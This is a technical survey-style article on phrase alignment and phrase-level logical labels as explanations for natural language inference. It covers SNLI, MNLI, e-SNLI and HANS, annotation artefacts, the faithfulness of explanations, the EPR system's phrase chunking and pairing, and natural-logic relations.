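# Phrase Alignment and Phrase-Level Logical Labels as Explanations of Natural Language Inference, and How Faithful They Are

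## Inference between sentences, and what a phrase-level explanation is

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. A system receives a premise, which it takes as true, and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Researchers also call the task recognising textual entailment. They have used it since the early 2000s to test how well programs handle meaning, and fact-checking systems now use it as a component.

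The most accurate NLI systems are neural networks that return a label without a reason. A phrase-level explanation offers a reason by pairing phrases in the premise with the corresponding phrases in the hypothesis, assigning each pair one of the same three labels, and computing the label of the whole sentence pair from these phrase labels. Whether the phrase labels actually produced the answer is a separate and harder question.

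### The task and its three labels

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) defines a hypothesis as an entailment if it is definitely true given the premise, a contradiction if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. "Definitely" has its everyday sense. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, told their annotators to use the text and whatever they knew about the world. A man who leans over a pickup truck therefore counts as touching it, although this doesn't follow by logic alone.

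Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic*, use a pair about fishing as an illustration. The hypothesis is "There is one man holding the net", and the premise that a system has to compare it with is "Several men helping each other pull in a fishing net".

The sentence label is contradiction. This label is correct only if "one man" means exactly one, since one man also holds a net when several do, and if both sentences describe the same scene rather than different boats. Bowman and colleagues saw that they had to decide whether to treat paired sentences as describing the same scene. Their example is two reports of a boat sinking that differ only in the ocean, the Pacific in one and the Atlantic in the other. The reports contradict each other if they describe the same sinking and are neutral if they do not. Bowman and colleagues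 chose the same-scene reading and had annotators write about photographs, which makes that reading natural.

This choice leads to errors outside the dataset. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, paired factual claims with Wikipedia sentences that were mostly about something else. When a language model trained on the Bowman data called such a pair a contradiction, it was correct about 8% of the time. Chen and colleagues had picked pairs on which another NLI model already reported a relation, so the ordinary error rate is lower than this result suggests, but the errors fairly clearly come from the choice. The choice also matters for phrases, because "several men" and "one man" conflict only if they describe the same group.

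Annotators agreed least on the neutral label. Bowman and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) suggests this is because the neutral label covers cases that have little in common logically: unrelated sentences, hypotheses more specific than their premise, and inferences that fail on pragmatic grounds.

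### The example, phrase by phrase

A span is any continuous run of words, and a phrase is a span that is a unit of meaning. Wu and colleagues analyse the fishing pair as follows.

| Premise phrase | Hypothesis phrase | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| several men | one man | contradiction |
| pull in a fishing net | holding the net | entailment |
| helping each other | none | unaligned |

Phrase alignment pairs phrases that correspond, whether or not their meanings agree. "Several men" is paired with "one man" because both phrases describe who is at the net, even though they conflict. "Helping each other" is unaligned because nothing in the hypothesis is about cooperation. An induction rule then computes the sentence label from the phrase labels. Here, one contradictory pair makes the two sentences contradictory, however well the other phrases match.

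An explanation in this form implies how the sentence label should change when a phrase changes. If the hypothesis had been "There are some men holding the net", the contradictory phrase pair would be gone, the remaining pair would still be an entailment, and the sentence label should change to entailment. A human annotator's explanation for the original sentence pair is looser: "There cannot be one man and several men at same time." It singles out the same two contradictory phrases but doesn't mention the net.

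### Four datasets

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), created by Bowman and colleagues, contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Its premises are captions of photographs. Crowd workers saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions for the photograph, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

The Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI) repeats the procedure on more varied English. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) presents 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Only five genres appear in the training data, so a "matched" test set covers those five and a "mismatched" one covers the rest.

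e-SNLI adds human reasons to SNLI. For each pair, annotators who already knew the label highlighted the words they thought essential to it and then wrote a one-sentence explanation using them. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, set different highlighting rules for each label: at least one premise word for entailment, words in both sentences for contradiction, and hypothesis words only for neutral. Such highlights are a rationale, a part of the input that someone marks as the reason for a label. They do not record which word answers to which, or how the two relate.

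*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a diagnostic test of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. In each pair, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Half the pairs are entailments and half are not, so a model that relies on shared words gets the non-entailments wrong. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart in these sentences.

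### High accuracy without inference

*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) lists SNLI accuracies from about 90% to 94.7%. A program that never reads the premise can achieve a good part of this score, so high accuracy does not by itself show that a model compares the two sentences and reasons from one to the other.

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone. It got 67% of the test labels right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it got about 53%. The classifier was exploiting annotation artefacts, which are patterns in the hypotheses that result from the writing task and help predict the label. Workers had to write many sentences quickly, and they relied on a few shortcuts. For an entailment they made the premise vaguer, so "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. For a contradiction they used "nobody" or wrote that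 the people in the photograph were sleeping. For a neutral hypothesis they added a purpose or a detail, which also made it longer. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors."

Other work supports this. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and argued that genuine inference should depend on both sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found strong artefacts in hypotheses written by language models, so hurried crowd workers are not the only source of the problem.

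A dataset can contain artefacts without full NLI models using them. To test whether models do use them, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and pairs it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three strong models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap suggests that the model used artefacts but does not prove it, because some of the hard pairs may be harder for anyone.

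HANS gives more direct evidence. A model that assumes a premise entails any sentence made from its words will infer "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor". The MNLI training set does little to discourage this assumption, since 2,158 examples fit it and 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. All did well on the MNLI test set, but most of their scores were below 10% on the HANS pairs where the assumption fails, although guessing would score 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, got none of the pairs that swap subject and object right. The weakness persists in models of that size. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained BERT scores 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads.

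Large language models are much better at the task, but their benchmark scores are similarly ambiguous. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the test pairs and measured how much of its margin over chance each system kept. Systems that answer without first reasoning in writing kept 36–72% of it on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset written to fool strong models. Because the models might have memorised MNLI, they also built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some pairs imitated MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. Without nouns, all eight language models kept more of their margin on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others, which suggests that they were using the cues rather than memory.

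These models labeled 93–98% of the cue-free pairs correctly when the words were left intact. Most of those pairs had a single annotator, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the models can evidently draw such inferences without a cue. An MNLI score doesn't show whether they did so on any given pair, because the cue and the inference lead to the same label.

Asking for a reason as well as a label makes guessing harder. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to predict labels and another to write explanations, both from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, the first model predicted 66 labels correctly, while the second wrote about seven correct explanations.

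### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation may give a good reason for a prediction without showing how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

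Their example of plausibility without a guarantee of faithfulness is a text generator attached to a classifier and trained on human explanations. One of the models that Camburu and colleagues built works much like this. A classifier computes the label from a numerical encoding of the two sentences, and a second component takes the same encoding and the predicted label and writes a sentence in the style of the annotators. Removing the second component from the finished system would not change any label. Given the fishing pair, it might well write that one man cannot be several men, which a reader would find plausible even if the classifier had relied on some cue in the hypothesis instead. The sentences were often not even plausible. Among the first 100 test pairs, only about 35% of the explanations were correct when the label was right. Part of the reason is that the generator was weak, since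 Camburu and colleagues had tuned the system for label accuracy alone.

An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. A hypothesis-only classifier can simply add up a weight for each word in the hypothesis, so a list of those weights is a completely faithful account of its prediction. But readers would not accept "the hypothesis contains the word *sleeping*" as a reason why one sentence contradicts another.

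Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the second of the two failures, the convincing explanation that is false. They imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality or correct answers provided by humans, since both measure what people expect a model to do. By that standard, a match between a model's phrase labels and those of human annotators is evidence only of plausibility. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Researchers have not settled how to measure it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and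 can give different results.

### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

Post-hoc explanation means taking a trained model that was not built to explain itself and trying to work out which parts of the input mattered. The alternative is to build a model that derives its answer from its explanation. EPR (Explainable Phrasal Reasoning), the system of Wu and colleagues, does this by computing the sentence label only from its phrase labels. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) takes the same approach with SLR-NLI (Span Logical Reasoning), because accurate NLI models can be right for the wrong reasons. If a premise describes a man in a wetsuit walking out of the water, and the hypothesis adds "carrying a surfboard", SLR-NLI marks that span as neutral and the others as entailed, and a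 fixed rule then makes the sentence label neutral.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that a built-in explanation is faithful. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Another of Camburu and colleagues' models shows why. It writes an explanation first, and a separate network then predicts the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell by about two points, to 81.7%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64%. The predicted label does depend on the explanation in this model. But the label can be inferred from the wording of an e-SNLI explanation about 97% of the time, so the component that writes the explanation could pick a label first, using some shortcut, and then write an explanation to match. The same doubt applies to EPR, because its induction rule guarantees that the sentence label comes from the phrase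 labels but doesn't constrain how the phrase labels are produced.

### What Wu and colleagues ask of a phrase-level explanation

Wu and colleagues set three requirements for a system. It should find the corresponding phrases in the two sentences and identify the logical relation between them. It should derive the sentence label from those relations, which EPR does with formulas from fuzzy logic. And it should learn to do this from sentence labels alone, without annotated phrases, which is called weak supervision.

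A phrase-level explanation must state how the phrases are related, so methods that only show which words go together don't qualify. Linking "several men" to "one man" is not an explanation unless the method also marks them as conflicting. The e-SNLI highlights don't state relations either, so they can't serve as a standard of comparison. Wu and colleagues also call the highlights incomplete, and collected their own phrase annotations. Deriving the sentence label from the phrase relations makes the explanation part of the prediction, whereas the added text generator produced a commentary on it.

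Wu and colleagues consider weak supervision the most important of the three. Without it, they argue, the system would just be learning two tasks side by side, and the second would need a huge number of human phrase labels. Weak supervision also makes a model's agreement with human labels more informative, because a model trained on those labels will tend to reproduce them whether or not it reasons with them.

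However, sentence labels give very little information about phrases. For the fishing pair, the only label in the training data is "contradiction". A model that attributed the contradiction to "pull in a fishing net" and "holding the net" would satisfy the induction rule just as well as one that attributed it to the number of men. The model can learn that these two phrases don't conflict only from other training pairs, where people hold nets and there is no contradiction.

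## Cutting sentences into phrases and pairing them

EPR first cuts both sentences into phrases and pairs the ones that correspond. It does this with fixed rules and a ready-made language model, so the sentence labels that train the rest of the system aren't used to train this stage. Every later step has to use these phrases and pairs, even when they are wrong.

### From words to phrases

A text-analysis program called spaCy tags every word with its part of speech and marks the noun phrases. Wu and colleagues then apply four rules in order, and a word that one rule has used is no longer available to the next:

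1. A preposition and the noun phrase after it form a prepositional phrase.
2. Each remaining noun phrase is a phrase.
3. A verb forms a verb phrase, together with any auxiliary or "not" before it and any particle after it.
4. Each leftover content word, such as an adjective or an adverb, is a phrase by itself.

Their example is "The woman is showing off her blue dog at the playground". The first rule extracts "at the playground", the second extracts "the woman" and "her blue dog", and the third extracts "is showing off", which leaves nothing for the fourth. The second rule does not extract "the playground" as a noun phrase because the first rule has already used it.

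EPR discards any words its rules leave over, such as "there is" in the fishing hypothesis. In *Neural Fuzzy Logic Reasoning for Natural Language Inference*, a master's thesis on the system, Wu (2022) lists the word classes this affects: prepositions, auxiliaries, conjunctions, determiners, numerals, particles and pronouns. Some of these words do matter to inference, although Wu defends dropping them because they have no meaningful content and play no role in reasoning. In "The dog is not brown", "not" has no main verb to attach to, so the rules as written would drop it and produce the same phrases as for "The dog is brown". This problem rarely shows up in SNLI because negated verbs make up less than 1% of the data.

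The rules also produce smaller phrases than those in the analysis of the fishing pair. That analysis treats "holding the net" as one phrase, but an EPR verb phrase does not include its object. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, "enjoying a day" becomes "enjoying" and "a day".

### Pairing by mutual similarity

EPR compares phrases by turning each one into two vectors with Sentence-BERT, a language model fine-tuned on paraphrases so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The local vector comes from encoding the phrase alone. The global vector comes from encoding the whole sentence and averaging the vectors of the phrase's words. "The net" has the same local vector in a sentence about fishing and a sentence about tennis, but different global vectors.

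The similarity of a premise phrase p and a hypothesis phrase h is a weighted average of two cosines, each of which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and lower the more they diverge:

sim(p, h) = γ · cos(pᴳ, hᴳ) + (1 − γ) · cos(pᴸ, hᴸ)

G marks the global vectors and L the local ones. Wu and colleagues set γ to 0.6, so context counts for slightly more than the phrase itself. Of the six values they tried, 0.4 gave the best sentence accuracy on SNLI and 1.0 the best on MNLI, but they chose 0.6 because it gave the best agreement with human phrase labels. Using those labels to choose γ is a small departure from weak supervision. The only annotated SNLI pairs they describe are the 100 on which they also report their results, so those results may be slightly too high, but the effect can't be large because they chose only one number from six options.

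Two phrases form a pair only if each is the other's closest match. Suppose the premise is the blue-dog sentence and the hypothesis is "A lady is walking a dog". The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| | a lady | is walking | a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| the woman | **0.84** | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| is showing off | 0.25 | **0.48** | 0.22 |
| her blue dog | 0.33 | 0.28 | **0.81** |
| at the playground | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

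The 0.81 for the two dogs could come from a global cosine of 0.85 and a local cosine of 0.75, since 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.81. The three bold cells are the highest in both their row and their column, so they become pairs. "At the playground" is closest to "is walking", but "is walking" is closer to "is showing off", so "at the playground" stays unaligned.

The result is correct, but a small change in the scores would have altered it. If the two verbs had scored 0.40 instead of 0.48, "is walking" would have been paired with "at the playground" and "is showing off" would have had no partner. The rule also sets no minimum similarity. The highest score in the table is always the highest in its row and column, so even two unrelated sentences yield at least one pair, as long as each contains a phrase. This matters for MNLI, where Wu and colleagues found that neutral sentence pairs often share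 few related phrases. Finally, the rule is one-to-one, so a phrase that corresponds to two phrases in the other sentence can be paired with only one of them.

### Why it matters which sentence has the extra phrase

Wu and colleagues show why unaligned phrases can't be ignored. If the premise is "People are shopping for fruit" and the hypothesis adds "in the market", the sentence label is neutral, because the people might be shopping somewhere else. If the sentences are swapped, the label is entailment, because people who are shopping for fruit in the market are shopping for fruit.

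An extra phrase in the hypothesis usually adds a claim that the premise doesn't support, while an extra phrase in the premise usually just adds detail the hypothesis doesn't need. There are exceptions, such as "Nobody is shopping in the market", which does not entail "Nobody is shopping" because negation reverses the direction in which detail can be dropped. EPR therefore keeps unaligned phrases, pairs each with an artificial empty phrase, and labels them too.

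Unaligned phrases are common. In the 100 SNLI pairs that Wu and two colleagues annotated, 70% had an unaligned phrase in the premise and about 33% had one in the hypothesis. One case suggests an error in SNLI. The premise has people shopping for vegetables at an outdoor market, the hypothesis has them shopping for "veggies and fruit", and the SNLI label is entailment. EPR left "fruit" unaligned and predicted neutral. Wu considers this the better answer, which seems right because the premise doesn't mention fruit.

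### Aligners that learn from human links

Pairing phrases for inference is older than neural NLI. *A Phrase-Based Alignment Model for Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney, Galley and Manning, 2008) presents an aligner called MANLI. Its four operations are linking equal phrases, linking unequal phrases, marking a premise phrase as unaligned, and marking a hypothesis phrase as unaligned. In the paper's example, the premise is "In most Pacific countries there are very few women in parliament" and the hypothesis is "Women are poorly represented in parliament". MANLI can link "very few" to "poorly represented" without deciding which word goes with which, and can leave "in most Pacific countries there" unaligned.

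MANLI does not cut first and pair afterwards. Any span can serve as a phrase, and the program searches for the cutting and the pairing that score best together. The score of an alignment is the sum of the scores of its operations:

s(E) = Σ w · Φ(e), summed over the operations e in the alignment E

Φ(e) is a list of features of one operation, such as its type, the length of the phrases, their similarity according to dictionaries and text statistics, and whether the neighbouring words also match. The weights w come from 800 sentence pairs in which people marked the corresponding words. Since there are too many possible alignments to check them all, the search starts with everything unaligned and makes partly random changes that increasingly favour high scores.

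On 800 test pairs, MANLI reached an F1 of 85.3% against the human links. GIZA++, the standard aligner for machine translation, reached 74.8%, and an aligner built at Stanford for inference reached 79.1% after a generous correction for punctuation. A simple method that links every hypothesis word to its most similar premise word reached 70.9%. It found most of the correct links, but it also made many false ones because it can't leave a hypothesis word unaligned.

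Phrases contributed little to this success. When MacCartney and colleagues restricted MANLI to single words, F1 fell by only 0.2%. They attributed the small drop to a lack of good information about which multi-word phrases are similar. Also, only about 2.6% of the human links involved longer phrases. Sentence-BERT now supplies much of the missing similarity information, so the result is weak evidence about whether phrases would help today.

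They also tested whether a good alignment is enough to decide an inference. They predicted "valid" whenever the alignment score passed a threshold, and were right on 60.3% of the test pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the best complete system of the time got 75.4%. Negation and words such as "might" can change the answer without changing the alignment much. EPR's labels on the phrase pairs are meant to capture what the alignment misses.

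### Aligners based on optimal transport

MANLI learns from links annotated by people, and EPR's pairing step is not trained. With optimal transport, the sentence labels can be used to train the alignment. Each word holds some "mass", and moving mass between two words costs more the less similar they are. A solver minimises the total cost of moving all the mass from one sentence to the other, Σ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ, where Cᵢⱼ is the cost per unit of mass moved between words i and j, and Pᵢⱼ is the amount moved. A large Pᵢⱼ means that words i and j are linked.

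The basic method gives every word a partner because it has to move all the mass. Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020), in *Rationalizing Text Matching*, avoid this by adding dummy words that can be linked to at zero cost. Suppose a premise has ten words, a hypothesis has six, and the alignment should contain three links. The method adds seven dummies to the hypothesis and three to the premise, so each side has thirteen items. If every real link has a positive cost, the lowest-cost solution links as many words as possible to dummies, leaving three real links.

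The solver is a sequence of simple matrix operations, so the error on the sentence label can pass back through it and change the vectors that determine the costs. On e-SNLI, with three links per sentence pair, the system classified 81.3% of the pairs correctly while using about 30% of the words. However, it links words rather than phrases, its links carry no logical relation, and it always uses three links, however much the two sentences have in common. A looser version lets the number of links vary and classified 82.4% of the pairs correctly, but used 69% of the words.

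Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023), in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*, offer the most direct test of EPR's pairing rule, although on words rather than phrases. One of their comparison methods, SimAlign, links two words if each is the other's closest match, then repeats the step. Unlike EPR, it also has a setting that leaves a word unaligned if nothing is similar enough. On entailment data in which 63.8% of the words have no counterpart, SimAlign scored 85.4%. A form of optimal transport that moves only part of the mass scored 92.2%, and the basic form, which must align everything, scored 20.6%. (These scores give credit for correctly unaligned words, so they are not comparable with MANLI's.) On Wikipedia sentences with only 8.3% unaligned words, SimAlign scored slightly higher, 94.8% against 93.9%.

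The mutual-closest rule therefore works well when two sentences say nearly the same thing, but less well on most NLI pairs, whose sentences differ more in meaning. Partial transport has settings that Arase and colleagues tuned on small sets of human-aligned sentences, and they tuned SimAlign's the same way. EPR would need a similar set to gain the same advantage.

### Recent aligners and unaligned text

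*Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) still uses the mutual-closest rule in its sentence-level baseline, SimAlign. Recent work on translation also allows for text without a counterpart. *MockConf* (2025), a dataset of interpreted speech, has an "addition" label for phrases that appear on only one side. *OmniAlign* (2026) aligns whole sentences between documents, and at each step of its first pass it either links two sentences or skips one, much as MANLI does with phrases.

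Large language models can align phrases when a prompt includes a few examples, but not always reliably. *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM* (2026) used a language model to align phrases across languages, and in about 10% of sentences the model named a phrase that wasn't there or left some text out. The paper gave unaligned text the same link as the next correctly aligned phrase. This is harmless for timing a translation, but in NLI it would hide extra phrases like "in the market", which are neutral because nothing matches them.

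*Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) comes closer to what EPR attempts. Its task is to find spans that play the same part in two sentences but differ in meaning, such as "restored" and "destroyed". Language models and systems trained for the task did best, but results were low overall. Human annotators agreed less on where a span begins and ends (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether two spans mean the same (0.87). They disagreed especially about expressions joined by "and", which one person marks as one span and another as two. Lozano and colleagues decided against using e-SNLI because its contradictory sentences are often so different that the whole sentence would count as the dissimilar span, which leaves few phrases to align.

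### Random phrases and random pairs

Wu and colleagues measured how much EPR depends on its first stage by replacing parts of that stage. One variant cuts each sentence at random into the same number of pieces. Another keeps the phrases but pairs them at random, with the same number of pairs. A third takes its phrases from a semantic-role labeller, a program that finds who did what to whom around each verb. The mean F-score averages five measures of overlap with human phrase labels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

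| Variant | Accuracy, local | Mean F, local | Accuracy, both | Mean F, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.33 | 58.98 | 84.53 | 56.04 |
| Semantic roles | 71.10 | 49.09 | 83.11 | 47.01 |
| Random phrases | 72.44 | 43.99 | 83.09 | 44.87 |
| Random pairing | 68.52 | 35.05 | 82.49 | 38.18 |

"Local" means the network that labels the pairs receives only the local vectors, and "both" means it receives the local and global vectors. Wu and colleagues ran each altered variant once and did not fine-tune the language model. The full system's mean F-score varied by about 0.3 between runs, so the large differences are almost certainly real.

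With local vectors, random pairing lowers the mean F-score from 58.98 to 35.05. Part of the drop is automatic, because two of the five measures directly check which phrases are unaligned. But the average of the other three, which concern the entailment, contradiction and neutral labels, also falls by about 20 points. Semantic roles do better than random phrases on this score but worse than the simple rules. Wu and colleagues suggest that spans organised around a verb are often incomplete.

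When the network also receives the global vectors, pairing phrases at random lowers sentence accuracy by only two points, to 82.5%, while the mean F-score falls by almost 18. Global vectors contain information about the whole sentence, so the network can evidently find the right label even when it compares "her blue dog" with "is walking". Sentence accuracy is therefore not a good measure of the quality of the phrases and pairs.

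Even with local vectors, accuracy is 68.5% when phrases are paired at random. Some random pairs will be correct by chance, since captions contain few phrases. Still, the figure is close to the 67% that Gururangan and colleagues got from the hypothesis alone, and words that hint at the label, such as "sleeping", are present however the phrases are paired.

### Errors that training cannot reach

EPR scores 76.61 for finding unaligned phrases in the premise and 51.80 in the hypothesis. All four versions that Wu and colleagues trained, with local or combined vectors and with or without fine-tuning, have the same scores. Human annotators scored 82.46 and 61.80 against each other. The gap between EPR and the annotators is larger for the hypothesis, where an extra phrase can determine whether the label is entailment or neutral.

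Training changes only the labels that the pairs receive, so it can't correct a wrong pair. If "one man" were not paired with "several men", EPR could not attribute the contradiction to the number of men, because its rules don't let an unaligned phrase count as a contradiction. To get the sentence label right, it would have to label some other pair contradictory. The network would then learn from a false example, and a reader would get a false explanation of a correct answer.

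Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristics could be better and suggest using more of the sentence's syntax. Learning the pairing from sentence labels, as Swanson and colleagues do, would let training correct some of these errors, but the model can also learn pairs that make the label easy to predict, whether or not the phrases correspond. EPR's pairing rule is cruder, but it avoids this risk because it isn't learned from the sentence labels.

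## The labels a phrase pair can carry

After EPR pairs "several men" with "one man", it assigns one of three labels to the relation between them, whereas earlier work used seven. The difference matters most in sentences with words such as "every", "no" and "not", where three labels aren't enough to work out the sentence label.

### The seven relations of natural logic

Natural logic is a way of drawing inferences from sentences without first translating them into formulas. The tradition goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. Most of the systems below build on the version in *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009).

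The labels are based on treating the meaning of a word as a set, so "crow" stands for the set of all crows. Two sets divide the world into four regions: things in both sets, things only in the first, things only in the second, and things in neither. The relation between two words depends on which of these regions are empty.

| Relation | Word pair | Empty regions |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | first only; second only |
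| Forward entailment | crow, bird | first only |
| Reverse entailment | European, French | second only |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | both; neither |
| Alternation | cat, dog | both |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | neither |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | none |

Each of the four regions can be empty or not, which gives sixteen combinations. Nine of these are possible only if a word is true of nothing or of everything. MacCartney and Manning leave them out because such words are rare in ordinary speech.

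Negation and alternation both mean that nothing fits both words. Negation also means that everything fits one of them, as with "human" and "nonhuman". "Cat" and "dog" are an alternation because some things, such as rabbits, are neither. Most opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", are alternations. The same definitions work for sentences if we treat a sentence as the set of situations in which it is true, so the relation between a premise and a hypothesis is also one of the seven.

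### Joining relations along a sentence

The method turns the premise into the hypothesis one edit at a time. Each edit replaces, deletes or inserts a word or phrase, and produces a relation between the old sentence and the new one. Joining these relations in order gives the relation between premise and hypothesis. MacCartney and Manning use this example:

| Sentence | Edit | Relation to the sentence before | Relation to the premise |
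|---|---|---|---|
| Stimpy is a cat | | | |
| Stimpy is a dog | "cat" becomes "dog" | alternation | alternation |
| Stimpy is not a dog | insert "not" | negation | forward entailment |
| Stimpy is not a poodle | "dog" becomes "poodle" | forward entailment | forward entailment |

Joining alternation with negation gives forward entailment, because a cat can't be a dog and so is one of the things that are not dogs. Joining two forward entailments gives another, so the premise entails the hypothesis.

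This scheme treats unaligned phrases as deletions and insertions. Deleting "red" from "red car" gives forward entailment and inserting it gives reverse entailment, as with "in the market" in the fruit-shopping example. Some deletions give other labels, such as alternation when removing "refused to" turns "he refused to fight" into "he fought".

Joining two relations often loses information. "Cat" excludes "dog", and "dog" excludes both "kitten" and "rabbit", but this doesn't determine how "cat" relates to the other two, since a kitten is a cat and a rabbit isn't. Of the 49 possible joins, 17 allow more than one relation, and MacCartney and Manning's program treats all of these as independence. When they joined relations picked at random, all information was lost after five joins on average. The method also misses some simple inferences, such as the one from "Not every dog barks" to "Some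 dog doesn't bark".

### How context changes a relation

In the last edit of the Stimpy example, "dog" and "poodle" stand in reverse entailment, but the edit produced forward entailment between the sentences because the words came after "not". MacCartney and Manning use the term projection for how the words around a phrase pair determine the way its relation carries over to the whole sentence. For example, "dog" entails "animal", and this relation stays the same after "some" but reverses after "every".

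| Premise | Hypothesis | Relation of the nouns | Relation of the sentences | Sentence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some dog is barking | Some animal is barking | forward entailment | forward entailment | entailment |
| Every dog is barking | Every animal is barking | forward entailment | reverse entailment | neutral |
| Some animal is barking | Some dog is barking | reverse entailment | reverse entailment | neutral |
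| Every animal is barking | Every dog is barking | reverse entailment | forward entailment | entailment |

"Some" is upward monotone, meaning that it keeps the direction of the relation. "Every" reverses the direction for the noun that follows (downward monotone) but not for the rest of the sentence, so "Every child saw a dog" entails "Every child saw an animal". Two reversals cancel out, so "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes", because "without" and "nobody" each reverse the direction.

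Context can also remove a conflict. "Everyone was early" excludes "everyone was late", but "someone was early" and "someone was late" are independent, since they may be about different people. For the same reason, "A man is sleeping" doesn't contradict "A man is playing football" in strict natural logic, but it normally does in SNLI, where both sentences are read as describing the same scene. Some of natural logic's precision is therefore unwanted on SNLI.

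MacCartney and Manning built a program called NatLog on these rules. On FraCaS, a set of problems written to test particular features of language, it got 70% right and missed only one problem in the section on quantifiers (words such as "every", "some" and "no"). On RTE3, which has longer and more natural texts and only two labels, it got 59% right. Many RTE3 problems depend on paraphrase or on facts about the world, which the seven relations don't supply.

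### Reducing seven relations to three

Each of the seven relations falls under one of the three NLI labels. MacCartney and Manning give this grouping in a footnote, and Wu and colleagues use it to compare EPR with a seven-relation model. The last column below gives the correct sentence label when both words come after "It is not", as in "It is not a cat" and "It is not a dog". These labels follow from the projection rule for "not".

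| Phrase label | Relation | Word pair | Sentence label after "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | equivalence | couch, sofa | entailment |
| Entailment | forward entailment | crow, bird | neutral |
| Contradiction | negation | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
| Contradiction | alternation | cat, dog | neutral |
| Neutral | reverse entailment | bird, crow | entailment |
| Neutral | cover | animal, nonhuman | contradiction |
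| Neutral | independence | hungry, hippo | neutral |

When a phrase pair follows "not", none of the three phrase labels determines the sentence label, and a neutral pair can lead to any of the three. Even an induction rule that accounted for the "not" could not derive the sentence label from the phrase labels alone, because merging the labels removed the necessary information.

EPR avoids part of this problem by keeping the quantifier inside the phrase. It compares the whole phrase "every dog" with "every animal", and the classifier can learn that this pair is neutral. This works only when the quantifier and the changed word are in the same phrase. If the premise is "No child saw a dog" and the hypothesis is "No child saw an animal", the correct label is neutral, since a child may have seen a cat. EPR would compare "no child" with itself, "saw" with itself, and "a dog" with "an animal". Each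 pair is an entailment when read separately, so EPR would label the sentence pair as entailment.

Wu and colleagues accept the loss because fewer than 5% of SNLI examples contain an explicit quantifier, and because more labels make it harder to learn phrase labels from sentence labels alone.

The first reason is sound for accuracy on SNLI, but it doesn't apply to other text. It also means that a model trained on SNLI has few chances to learn what quantifiers do. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that most examples in SNLI and MNLI are upward monotone, and that models trained on these datasets do badly on downward monotone examples.

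The second reason is partly the number of possible label sets. A sentence with four phrases has 3⁴ = 81 under the three-label scheme and 7⁴ = 2,401 under the seven-relation one, but the training data supplies only one label for the whole sentence pair. A model trained only on sentence labels also has little information for telling reverse entailment from independence, because both make a sentence pair neutral.

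### Learning natural-logic relations from sentence labels

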